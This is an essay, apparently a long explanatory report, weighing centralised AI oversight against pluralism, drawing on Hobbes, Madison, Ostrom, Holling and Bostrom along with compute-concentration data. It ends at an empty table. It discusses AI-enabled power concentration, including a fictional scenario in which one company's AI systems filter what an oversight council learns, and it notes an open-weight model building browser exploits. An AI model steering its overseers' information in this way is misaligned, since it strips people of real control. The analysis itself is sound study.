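# Centralised oversight and pluralism as sources of stability and resilience under powerful AI

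## What is disputed, and what counts as centralised or plural

Centralised oversight and pluralism are two answers to the question of who should control powerful AI, meaning AI systems that can do most human mental work and can run in very large numbers and at great speed. Under centralised oversight, one authority makes and enforces the final decisions about what AI anyone may build or use. That authority might be a national government, an international agency or even a company. Under pluralism, several institutions with independent sources of power, such as states, courts, firms, universities or newspapers, can act, object and replace one another.

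Supporters of a single authority argue that powerful AI will let any of several developers do irreversible damage. In their view, no developer will hold back alone, for fear of falling behind, and a promise among rivals to hold back together will do little unless someone can enforce it. They conclude that one authority must be able to stop all of them. Pluralists object that whoever runs this authority will sometimes be mistaken and may one day be malicious, and that an authority with powerful AI at its command will be very hard to correct or remove. They argue that a society gets through bad rulers only if other institutions can notice the rulers' mistakes, refuse to take part in them and keep things running in the meantime. Each camp claims that its approach provides both stability (a system's tendency to return to its present state after a small disturbance) and resilience (how large a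 shock it can absorb and still work).

### One sovereign or many ambitions

Thomas Hobbes gave the argument for one authority its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651), with the English Civil War fresh in memory. He argued that agreements need force behind them, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". People who each follow their own judgement disagree about how to use their strength, cancel out one another's efforts, and are defeated by a much smaller group that acts together. Hobbes thought small alliances were unsafe too, because a slight addition to one side is enough to win, which tempts somebody to attack. This applies uncomfortably well to AI, which has about five leading developers. His remedy is to give all power to one man or to one assembly that decides by vote, so that there is a single will at the top. A world AI agency with a hundred member states and a voting rule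 could meet that requirement.

Hobbes despised arrangements that divide sovereign power. "Powers divided mutually destroy each other," he wrote, and he thought a state in which one body raises the money, another commands and three together make the laws was really three factions. He argued that if the law binds the sovereign, somebody must decide whether the sovereign has broken it and punish him if so, and that person is the true sovereign. If the law binds the new sovereign too, he also needs a judge above him. The chain either stops at a person whom nobody judges or never stops, and Hobbes expected a state with an endless chain to fall apart.

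James Madison offers a way out of this regress in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 in support of the proposed American constitution, though he does not mention Hobbes. The people in each office have both the legal means and the personal motive to resist the others, so no office has to sit at the top. In Madison's words, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." This requires that the members of one department have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and that they not depend on another department for their pay, or their independence is "merely nominal". Madison also wanted to divide power between the federal government and the states, and then among departments inside each. And he wanted a society with so many different interests that a majority would rarely unite to oppress the rest. He considered a guardian that stands above society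 and protects the weak, but judged it a precarious safeguard, since it might side with the oppressors or turn on everybody.

Madison argued for a stronger central government than the one America then had, so he was not simply Hobbes's opposite. He wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. But he opposed giving anyone unchecked final authority, and the modern dispute is about the same issue. A pluralist can accept a powerful AI regulator, provided that some other body can overrule or remove it. A defender of centralised oversight thinks that a dangerous project will escape control through that other body.

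### Why AI raises the stakes

Hobbes and Madison both assumed that rulers depend on other people for their power. Hobbes's sovereign is strong because his subjects lend him their strength, and Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist, and ask what has limited it. Heads of state have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom could turn on them. Company leaders have needed boards and executives. Everyone else has had less leverage, but still some, because they were needed as workers, customers and soldiers.

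AI could weaken all of these constraints at once. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Leaders of projects that large have had to persuade many people that the work was good, or at least acceptable. An AI workforce needs no persuading unless its developers have trained it to refuse some orders.

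In Madison's account of checks and balances, officials resist encroachment because their own pride and interest are tied to their office. If an AI system trained to do what the president wants held that office instead, the ambition that motivates this resistance would be gone, even though the organisation chart would be the same.

The other reason for alarm is that a single developer might pull far ahead. If AI systems take over AI research, the developer with the best systems improves them fastest, and the improved systems do still better research. People call a very fast run of this loop an intelligence explosion. 80,000 Hours think it could give one company a lasting advantage, but they also list reasons it might not: the explosion may never happen or may fizzle out, rivals may start their own soon afterwards, and competition may keep good models widely available. So far the lead has changed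 hands. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's combined index of capabilities on its release in November, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That gain is above the earlier trend, but the lead is far too small to let one company ignore the rest.

### How concentrated AI is in late 2026

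Concentration is tightest at the bottom of the supply chain. In the first quarter of 2026 the American company Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of AI chip sales by value, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, by the figures that Stead and Hobbs give. A handful of very large technology companies then buy most of the AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, or compute, at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, as Epoch AI calculated. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

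Compute is distributed even more unevenly by country. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. The American share is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story about Epoch AI's data, puts it at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American owners.

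The companies that build the strongest models only partly overlap with those that own the most computing capacity, and some own very little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. SpaceX, which has its own frontier AI division, has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. Madison's worry about who pays the judges applies closely here, since Anthropic competes with Google but depends on it for some of its computing capacity. Competing is also expensive. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

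Still, none of this amounts to a monopoly over AI. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026. The rest runs advertising systems and search features, and serves thousands of other businesses. Some of it could move to a new developer with enough money, although the leading companies have recently added compute faster than the world as a whole.

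### Five things to centralise or disperse

At least five things can be centralised or distributed, and centralising one does not require centralising the others. Much confusion in this debate comes from treating "centralised" as a single property.

Development, meaning how many organisations can build frontier models, is the most visible thing that can be centralised or plural. Access is separate, because a single developer could sell its best model to everyone on equal terms, while ten developers could each keep their best model for themselves. 80,000 Hours point out that companies already use some models internally without releasing them. Access is most dispersed for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In an Epoch AI experiment, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, which helps explain why the two camps view open-weight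 models differently.

AI rule-making is currently plural. The European Union, China and the United States each write their own rules and classify the technology differently. Enforcement, the power to make someone stop, can be far more centralised. No world legislature for AI exists, yet the American government's export controls on chips strongly influence how much computing power other countries get. 何 reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, partly because of those controls and partly because it relies on weaker chips.

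A thousand firms, ministries and newsrooms may be independent in law and still take their advice from copies of one model. They would then share its flaws and biases, which creates the risk of a common-cause failure, in which one underlying fault brings down several supposedly separate safeguards together. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. It classes them as actors because of their function, since they make consequential decisions and coordinate behaviour on a large scale, whether or not they have minds. One can doubt that today's systems are actors and still accept that who shapes them is a separate question from whether the institutions using them are independent.

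A fictional scenario in the overview by 80,000 Hours shows how reliance on one company's AI models can undo an otherwise plural arrangement. An American "Oversight Council" of officials and company executives takes charge of AI development. A company named Apex holds only three of the council's nine seats, but all of the council's AI systems run on Apex's architecture. Those systems draft the proposals, assess the options and filter what the members learn, so Apex gets its way even though the council still votes.

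### Multipolarity, anarchy, fragmentation and polycentric governance

People often confuse pluralism with several related ideas, including multipolarity. A multipolar world has several actors of comparable strength, while a unipolar world has one dominant actor. These terms describe only the relations between the strongest actors. If three empires each crush all dissent at home, the world is multipolar, but there is no pluralism inside any of them, and their citizens gain little from the balance of power. A unipolar world can also contain pluralism, at least for a while, if the dominant country has real courts, rival companies and a free press.

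Anarchy, the condition Hobbes feared, means that no shared rule binds anyone and people can object only by fighting. Fragmentation means that authority is divided into many parts that do not work together. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues see something like this in current AI law, which they describe as split among data protection, product safety, consumer protection, competition and national security, with no shared account of who is responsible for what. Adding another agency would increase the number of institutions without making any of them better able to check the others.

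The best-known version of the idea that many centres can form an orderly whole comes from a debate about American cities. Reformers around 1960 complained that big urban areas had "too many governments and not enough government", and they wanted to merge the counties, cities and special districts into one large unit, sometimes called "Gargantua". Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, replied that these many governments might be a system. They called it polycentric, meaning that it had many centres of decision-making that were formally independent of one another. Such centres behave as a system to the extent that they take one another into account, compete, make contracts, cooperate, and turn to some central mechanism when they cannot settle a conflict. They avoided the word "pluralism" because it already referred to society in general.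 They thought their concept suited international affairs too. They conceded that competition and collaboration among governments can do harm, in which case someone may have to decide for the whole area.

In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) wrote that the original paper, on which he was first author, had seriously neglected the general rules within which the centres act. He also distinguished monocentric from polycentric systems more sharply. In a monocentric system, a single office or body has the ultimate monopoly over legitimate force, and with it the power to set, enforce and alter the law. In a polycentric system, many bodies each have limited and fairly autonomous powers to do so, and none has the monopoly. Real systems mix the two. Ostrom regarded Madison's constitution as a polycentric design, but he warned that formal structure is not enough, because a single party can capture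 every office while the powers remain formally separate.

Polycentric governance means several overlapping centres of decision that act independently under some shared rules. This requires more than having many institutions. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared small police departments around Indianapolis with the large city force serving similar adjacent neighbourhoods, and repeated the comparison in several other metropolitan areas. Places with a mix of small, medium and large departments generally did better than places with only one or two large ones (Aligica and Tarko, 2012, *Polycentricity*). That is a good reason to doubt that overlap is always wasteful, but it is much weaker evidence about AI, because the harm from a badly run police department falls mostly on its own town, whereas a badly run AI developer might harm everyone.

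Order should not be part of the definition of polycentricity either. McGinnis, a political scientist in the Ostroms' tradition, proposes leaving it out because nobody can presume that many centres will produce an orderly result. This seems right, since including order would make pluralists right by definition: any system that collapsed would not count as polycentric.

### Counting independent actors

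A simple formula helps to show when a crowd of institutions is really a crowd. Write each actor's share of some resource as a fraction, square the shares, add them up and divide 1 by the total:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Four actors with equal shares give a value of 4. Unequal shares give a value below the number of actors, because squaring gives extra weight to larger shares. For example, three actors with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent give 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), which is about 2.6.

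Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) supplies the numbers for frontier developers. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are median estimates with wide margins, and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is well within them. Among the five, the shares come to roughly 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10 per cent, and the effective number is about 4.5. The same sum for other parts of the industry gives much lower figures. (Where only the largest shares are public, the result depends a little on how the remainder divides.)

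| Resource | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Making the most advanced semiconductors | TSMC, about 90% | about 1.2 |
| AI chip sales by value, early 2026 | Nvidia, 83% | about 1.4 |
| Countries receiving AI compute since 2022 | United States, 72% | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Compute used by five frontier developers, end of 2025 | OpenAI, 28% | about 4.5 |

The bottom row leaves out Chinese developers and everyone else outside the five, so it measures only how evenly matched the leaders are. It also treats them as independent. If Google could dictate to Anthropic by threatening to cut off its chips, counting the two as one actor would lower the figure from 4.5 to 3.1. That surely overstates Google's hold, since Anthropic has other suppliers, but it shows how much the figure depends on the firms' independence, which the shares do not measure. Ostrom and his co-authors likewise argued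 in 1961 that whether formally independent centres really act independently is an empirical question in each case.

Under these definitions, many AI companies under one regulator count as a case of centralised oversight if the regulator's decisions are final, even though development is dispersed and customers can choose among models. If a court can strike down the regulator's orders and a legislature can replace its head, the oversight is not centralised, because no single body has the final say. Two countries whose agencies have identical powers could therefore be classified differently because their appeals procedures differ.

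One project with internal checks is harder to classify. An example would be a single national AI laboratory with a safety board, an inspector and a rule that two directors must approve each new model. In Vincent Ostrom's extreme case of a command structure, the superior can order one subordinate to destroy another. If the head of the laboratory can dismiss the safety board, the board can only advise. If outside bodies appoint and pay its members, and its veto is binding, it can act as a real check. But the board still cannot replace a failing project, because nobody else has the chips, staff or models to take over. The arrangement is therefore centralised, with restraints that may be well worth having but meet only part of the definition of pluralism.

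Three companies that all answer to one president may be the least plural of these arrangements, even though they look the most plural. If they have the 50, 30 and 20 per cent shares from the example and the president can give binding orders to all three, the effective number drops from 2.6 to 1. It would still be 1 with thirty companies. If the president commands only the two larger companies, they count as a single actor with 80 per cent, and the effective number is about 1.5. Control can also be limited to some decisions. If the president can block the release of a model but has no say over its price, the effective number is 1 for releases and 2.6 for prices.

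## Stability and resilience are different properties

The distinction between stability and resilience comes from ecology. C. S. Holling drew it in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) for animal and plant populations, which can fluctuate wildly and still persist. In his terms, a system is more stable the less it fluctuates and the faster it returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, and it is resilient if the relationships among its parts survive.

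His main example was the forest of eastern Canada, where an insect called the spruce budworm attacks balsam fir. Most of the time predators and parasites keep the budworm rare, and the fir crowds the spruce and birch. When a run of dry years coincides with plenty of mature fir, the budworm multiplies faster than its enemies can eat it, kills much of the fir, and then collapses when it runs out of food. Spruce and birch regain ground, young fir grows back, and the cycle starts again. Six outbreaks had occurred since the early 1700s. Budworm numbers swing widely, but without the outbreaks the fir would drive out its competitors. Holling concluded that the forest owes its great resilience to its instability.

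*Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996) renamed the two properties. "Engineering resilience" is resistance to disturbance and speed of return, which is roughly what Holling had earlier called stability. "Ecological resilience" is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before different processes take control of it. Engineers who pursue engineering resilience aim for fail-safe designs, which should not break down, while biologists concerned with ecological resilience look for "safe-fail" designs, in which breakdowns are survivable. Which kind matters depends on how many states the system can settle in. If there is only one, the system will always return to it, and only the speed matters. If there are others, as with a grassland that can turn into scrub and stay scrub, it matters how large a disturbance would push the system into one of them. Both camps in the AI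 dispute believe that society has more than one such state. Supporters of centralised oversight mostly fear ruin by a reckless developer, while supporters of pluralism mostly fear a tyranny that nobody can remove.

### A worked example

Let x be a society's distance from normal order, and suppose that it changes over time according to

dx/dt = −kx(1 − x²/a²)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the distance changes. Close to normal, x²/a² is tiny, so the distance halves every 0.69/k units of time. At x = a the bracket is zero and the distance stays constant, but a small disturbance in either direction will grow. Beyond a, the bracket is negative, so the distance keeps growing and order never returns. So k sets how fast the society recovers, and a limits the size of the shocks it can survive.

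System A has k = 2 and a = 1, and system B has k = 0.5 and a = 3. After a shock of size 2, A moves rapidly away from order, at a rate of −2 × 2 × (1 − 4) = +12, while B returns slowly, at −0.5 × 2 × (1 − 4/9), or about −0.56. The large k that helps A recover quickly from small shocks also makes it collapse faster once a shock pushes it past the threshold a.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
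| Time to get from 0.5 back to 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| One shock of size 2 | never recovers | back to 0.1 after 6.6 |
| Largest steady push it can withstand | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The bottom row, however, favours A. A society under a continuous push away from order holds only if the push is weaker than its strongest pull back towards normal, which is about 0.385 × k × a. A steady push of 0.7 would displace A somewhat but would eventually destroy B. B is also more vulnerable to repeated shocks because it recovers slowly. A second shock of size 2, in the same direction and less than about 1.9 time units after the first, would push it out of its basin, the set of starting points from which a system returns. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) treats this problem in general. The size of the basin predicts long-run survival only if shocks are rare enough for the system to recover fully between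 them. Fast recovery therefore helps a society survive a series of shocks, even if it doesn't help it survive a single one.

A system can gain one property while losing the other. Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), in *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, measured both in laboratory yeast, which cannot feed itself properly when too few cells remain. When they diluted the yeast more each day or gave it less sugar, it recovered more slowly and could survive losing fewer cells, though the two properties declined at different rates. But in a simulation of the same yeast, changing two conditions at once in opposite directions could speed up recovery while reducing the loss it could survive. Böttcher, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Local versus global stability in dynamical systems with consecutive Hopf-Bifurcations*, found that in mathematical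 models, including one of a power grid, the basin (the set of states from which the system recovers) was largest just before the system lost its ability to recover from even small disturbances. These results don't establish a theory of government, but they show that a system that recovers quickly from small disturbances is not necessarily safe from large ones.

### Robustness, safety and lock-in

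A robust system barely moves when a shock hits it. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, call this resistance and define it as the external pressure needed to produce a given amount of disturbance. Robustness could protect system A despite its small *a*, for example if strong defences meant that a shock that would have moved it by 2 moved it by only 0.5.

Safety means staying out of unacceptable conditions, and a resilient system may fail that test. Suppose many people die whenever x exceeds 1.5. System B recovers from a shock of size 2, but it spends about 0.9 time units in the lethal range on its way back. *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (2015) offers a measure of safety in this sense, the share of starting states, after a large shock, from which a system stays within a desirable range up to a given time. AI policy has also begun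 to treat safety and resilience as separate tasks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, has a chapter on societal resilience, separate from its chapters on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 recommends stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats. Infrastructure that keeps running through an attack raises a, and detection tools mostly raise k.

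Lock-in is a state that the people living under it can no longer change. In the model, x = 0 is then a bad state, and a is larger than any push its inhabitants can give. Resilience is undesirable in this case. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, polluted lakes and dictatorships can both be highly resilient, and people who want to be rid of them have to find ways to make them less resilient.

### Stability of what?

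Carpenter and colleagues insist that anyone who talks about resilience should specify "of what to what". Political argument often skips this step, and "stability" can refer to at least five things. A ruler is stable if he stays in office. A regime is stable if the same party, family or army stays in charge when the ruler dies. A constitution lasts if people go on gaining and losing power by the same rules. Peace lasts if disputes do not turn into wars, whoever governs. And civilisation lasts if enough people, knowledge and working institutions remain to rebuild from the loss of all the rest. (Some writers on AI use "stability" for a balance of power between rivals, but that is a possible cause of order, and whether it produces any is a separate matter.)

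An event that destroys one of these systems can be a small disturbance to another. An election defeat ends a government but is routine under a constitution. A revolution may end the constitution but leave the civilisation largely intact. Conversely, a president who cancels elections to stay in office makes his own position more stable by destroying the constitution.

The best case for centralised oversight is that it could preserve peace and civilisation, but such an authority can most easily stabilise its own rule. If it stayed in charge for fifty years, that would be no evidence that everyone else was safer. Pluralists have a similar problem with resilience. A constitution that has survived forty changes of government has shown that it is resilient to changes of government, but this is little evidence of how it would cope with an engineered pandemic.

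Resilience can also depend on outside help. Carpenter and colleagues describe regions that get through droughts only because the state sends supplies. Each region looks resilient by itself, but if many of them need help in the same year, the state may be in trouble. Similarly, a country with weak AI oversight might look resilient only because its neighbours would help it in a crisis.

Syria shows that a regime can survive a shock that destroys the country's peace. Bashar al-Assad's rule looked secure in early 2011. The civil war that followed had killed more than 100,000 people by 2013, yet Assad held on until December 2024. Calling such a dictatorship "stable" or "resilient" may be accurate, but those words don't describe how its subjects fare, and resilience would make a permanent dictatorship worse.

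Italy is the opposite case. Taleb and Treverton (*The Calm Before the Storm*, 2015) count 14 prime ministerial terms there in the 25 years to 2015, under a constitution in force since 1948. Italy's governments are unstable, but its constitution has been resilient. It is harder to say whether the instability explains the resilience. In the budworm forest, Holling could trace how each outbreak rescued the spruce and birch. Taleb and Treverton offer a comparable mechanism for Italy, in which frequent turnover limits cronyism and accustoms citizens to change. That is plausible, but a constitution might also last in spite of short-lived governments, and one country is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

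### Calm that hides fragility

Nassim Taleb, who writes on risk, and Gregory Treverton, an intelligence analyst, make the bolder claim that suppressing small disturbances makes large ones worse. They argue that centralisation reduces ordinary deviations, such as local officials pocketing public funds, but magnifies those that still occur, such as a disastrous national reform. They add that harm grows faster than the size of the shock, just as a ten-foot fall does far more than ten times the damage of a one-foot fall. If harm rises with the square of the shock's size, ten shocks of size 1 do 10 units of harm in total, while a single shock of size 10 does 100. A state that replaces the ten small shocks with the single large one therefore looks calmer but suffers more harm.

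The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that suppressing small shocks combines them into a big one, when sometimes it eliminates them. "You don't avoid having big fires by avoiding small fires," Taleb told an interviewer in The Global Observatory's *Risk and Robustness* (2014). This is true of many forests, where dead wood piles up between burns, but not of kitchens, where nothing accumulates when somebody puts out a burning pan. The argument therefore applies only where something builds up or wears away during the calm. In the lakes that Carpenter and colleagues studied, phosphorus from farm runoff builds up in the sediment for years while the water stays clear, reducing the amount of extra pollution that would turn the lake green.

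For states, Taleb and Treverton rely mostly on examples, which are weak. They contrast centralised Syria, which fell apart, with decentralised and quarrelsome Lebanon, which absorbed the refugees. One of their five marks of fragility is having no record of surviving shocks, but the Assad regime had already survived an uprising in Hama in 1982. Lebanon's debts were growing, and its banks and currency collapsed from 2019. They write that Italy "shows no signs of fragility", although it owed more than a year's national output and they call debt perhaps the most critical source of fragility. They also do not test their five marks against existing forecasting models. *Estimating State Instability* (2012), an article in a CIA journal, lists three such models built with American government sponsorship. They do concede that no method can establish with confidence whether a country is stable. Historical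 data on many states would be needed to find out whether centralised ones break down more often.

The idea is older than their essay. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces it to the economist Hyman Minsky, who wrote decades ago about the instability of stability. A weaker version, that a long calm is poor evidence of resilience, survives the objections. In the worked example, an observer could estimate k almost exactly from a disturbance of 0.1 but could hardly estimate a, because the term containing a slows the recovery by only 1 per cent in system A and 0.1 per cent in system B. An observer who had seen only small disturbances would rate A the better system and would see no sign of the cliff. Without any disturbances, the observer could estimate neither number, so calm is not evidence of fragility either.

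### When the two aims conflict

The claims "central control keeps order" and "independent institutions let a society survive shocks" can both be true, because the first can be about k and the second about a. Many measures improve one without hurting the other. For example, a duty to report AI accidents within three days should speed up the response without taking anything away from anyone who would be needed in a catastrophe.

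Stability and resilience conflict when small disturbances preserve something that a society needs to withstand large ones. Holling gives the example of grasslands in eastern and southern Africa, where wild herds used to graze in intense bursts. The grazing favoured tough, deep-rooted grasses, and between bursts more productive but thirstier grasses gained ground. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady grazing by a moderate number of cattle. Output rose, but the thirstier grasses took over, and a drought of a kind the land had always survived could then turn it into scrub. People can also come to depend on the stability. In the 1950s and 1960s, insecticide held the Canadian budworm at moderate levels and pulp mills expanded as a result, while the forest became more vulnerable to an outbreak worse than any before. By the late 1970s, an inventory showed that there would not be enough wood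 for the mills.

An AI authority could repeat both mistakes. If it closed every laboratory but one to prevent minor accidents, it would disperse the engineers who could have taken over when that laboratory failed. Hospitals and banks would also come to depend on the one that remained. Regular changes of leadership may work like the grazing herds, since officials who have never handed over power have had no practice at it.

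Tight control does not always end this way. Holling's counterexample is warm-blooded animals. Birds and mammals hold their body temperature within a narrow band, close to the lethal limit, and have flourished. They can survive internal temperatures across a range of only about 20 degrees Celsius, against about 40 for cold-blooded land animals, but they can stay active in places where a lizard could not. They regulate their temperature with five mechanisms, from sweating to burning more energy. None is especially efficient, and each works over a somewhat different range. Holling contrasts this overlap with management agencies that pursued efficiency until they lost touch with what they were managing.

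Suppressing a type of disturbance also has little downside when such disturbances are never small and don't help maintain any useful capacity. Engineered pandemics meet both conditions, whereas a society may need occasional changes of government to stay in practice.

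## The argument that many actors make catastrophe likely

If a single engineered pandemic could ruin a civilisation, it matters how many people can start one. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses this idea to make the best-known case for central control. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than good policy.

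His main illustration is a world of "easy nukes", in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have the weapon. In the imagined world, a government could close its physics departments, but foreign scientists would rediscover the method. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Among billions of people, hundreds would probably destroy a city, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for ransom.

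Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population.

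The default condition has three parts. States cannot watch their territory closely enough to stop practically every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Many act largely for money, status or convenience, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

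### Four kinds of vulnerability

In Bostrom's Type 1 vulnerability, which he calls "easy nukes", a technology makes mass destruction so easy that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, can cause it. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage one act does. Most cities would survive if a five-person team needed a year to build one small nuclear device. But if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

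In Type 2a, a handful of powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. The Cold War nuclear balance became more stable once each superpower had missile submarines that the other could not reliably find. If submarines had been easy to track, whichever side struck first would have suffered fairly little damage, and mutual fear could have started a war. Bostrom also classes a race to build superintelligent AI as Type 2a. In Type 2b, a great many actors each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, as with carbon emissions if the climate were several times more sensitive than it is.

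Type 0 is bad luck, in which everyone agrees to go ahead with a technology that they have all misjudged. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

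Central control helps much more with some of these than with others. Against easy nukes, Bostrom wants policing good enough to intercept anybody who starts preparing an attack. A single state that refused to police its citizens would leave everyone exposed, so somebody must be able to compel it. Domestic policing does little against a Type 2a danger, where the states themselves are the threat, and Bostrom thinks it could even make such dangers worse. An authority above the states would help there and could also make each state cut its emissions. But it gives no automatic protection against Type 0, because by definition well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead too.

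Bostrom considers two milder remedies and finds them insufficient. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. Changing people's motives would reduce Type 1 risk surprisingly little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause devastation with a new technology. For example, if the number needed is between the residual's current size and a ten-thousandth of it, with each factor of ten equally likely, halving the residual helps only if the number needed is more than half the current size. The chance of that is 0.30/4, or about 7.5 per cent.

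### How far Bostrom endorses the conclusion

That leaves preventive policing and global governance, and Bostrom concludes that general protection needs both. He illustrates intensive policing with a hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones round their neck, AI software scans the recordings as they arrive, and an officer reviews anything suspicious and can send the police. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. For global governance, either a strong international institution or a superpower dominant enough to impose its will on everyone in an emergency would be enough.

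Bostrom's argument is more guarded than the plea for a world police state that people often take it to be. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, he says, we have a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance. Other considerations could outweigh that reason, and he does not try to settle whether they do.

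He also acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down unusual people. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never again permit an experiment that could show a better way. Waiting until a black ball appears would reduce these dangers, but a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. As a compromise, he proposes building the system early and leaving it mostly idle, which he admits amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism". Several independent parties could each hold a key, so that none could use the system alone. He leaves open how well that would work in practice.

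### The arithmetic

Suppose that each of n actors has a probability q of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and that they act independently. One actor gets through the year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − q, and all n of them do so with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The yearly risk is therefore

risk = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each actor has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, ten actors give a yearly risk of about 1 per cent and a thousand give about 63 per cent. Bostrom states the general result that the probability that somebody acts tends to one as the number of independent actors grows.

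Time works in the same way as numbers. Ten actors over a century run the same 63 per cent risk as a thousand actors in a year, and even a single actor has a chance of about 9.5 per cent over a century. So reducing the number of actors postpones the catastrophe, but it doesn't make the world safe unless q also falls. (The value of q is only an illustration. Nobody has measured it for AI developers or for anyone else.)

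Catastrophe can happen even if every actor means well. Suppose a hundred scientists discover an easy way to make nuclear weapons. All of them want what is best for the world, but each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would be best to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 99.4 per cent. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If the scientists voted and kept to the result, a majority for publishing would be almost impossible. This supports binding decisions, but the body that makes them could be large and divided.

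The formula depends heavily on its assumptions, including that actors fail independently. If a thousand companies ran copies of one model, and the catastrophe could come only from a flaw in that model, they would all fail in the same year or not at all. The yearly risk would be 0.1 per cent, the same as for one company. Pluralists value independent institutions because they don't all fail together, but independence also creates the most separate chances for somebody to do something irreversible. Actors also influence one another. Racing can raise everybody's q, and fear of retaliation can lower it.

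The formula also treats all actors as equally capable. If ten leading developers each have a q of 0.1 per cent and 990 weaker ones each have a q of 0.001 per cent, the total probability falls from 63 per cent to about 2 per cent. These figures describe AI today more accurately, but only while the weaker developers stay weak. The open-weight model that cheaply built attacks on Firefox suggests that some dangerous abilities spread quickly.

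The basic calculation also leaves out defence. If defences stop 90 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, q falls to a tenth of its value. The table starts from a q of 0.1 per cent and assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| Number of actors | No defence | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
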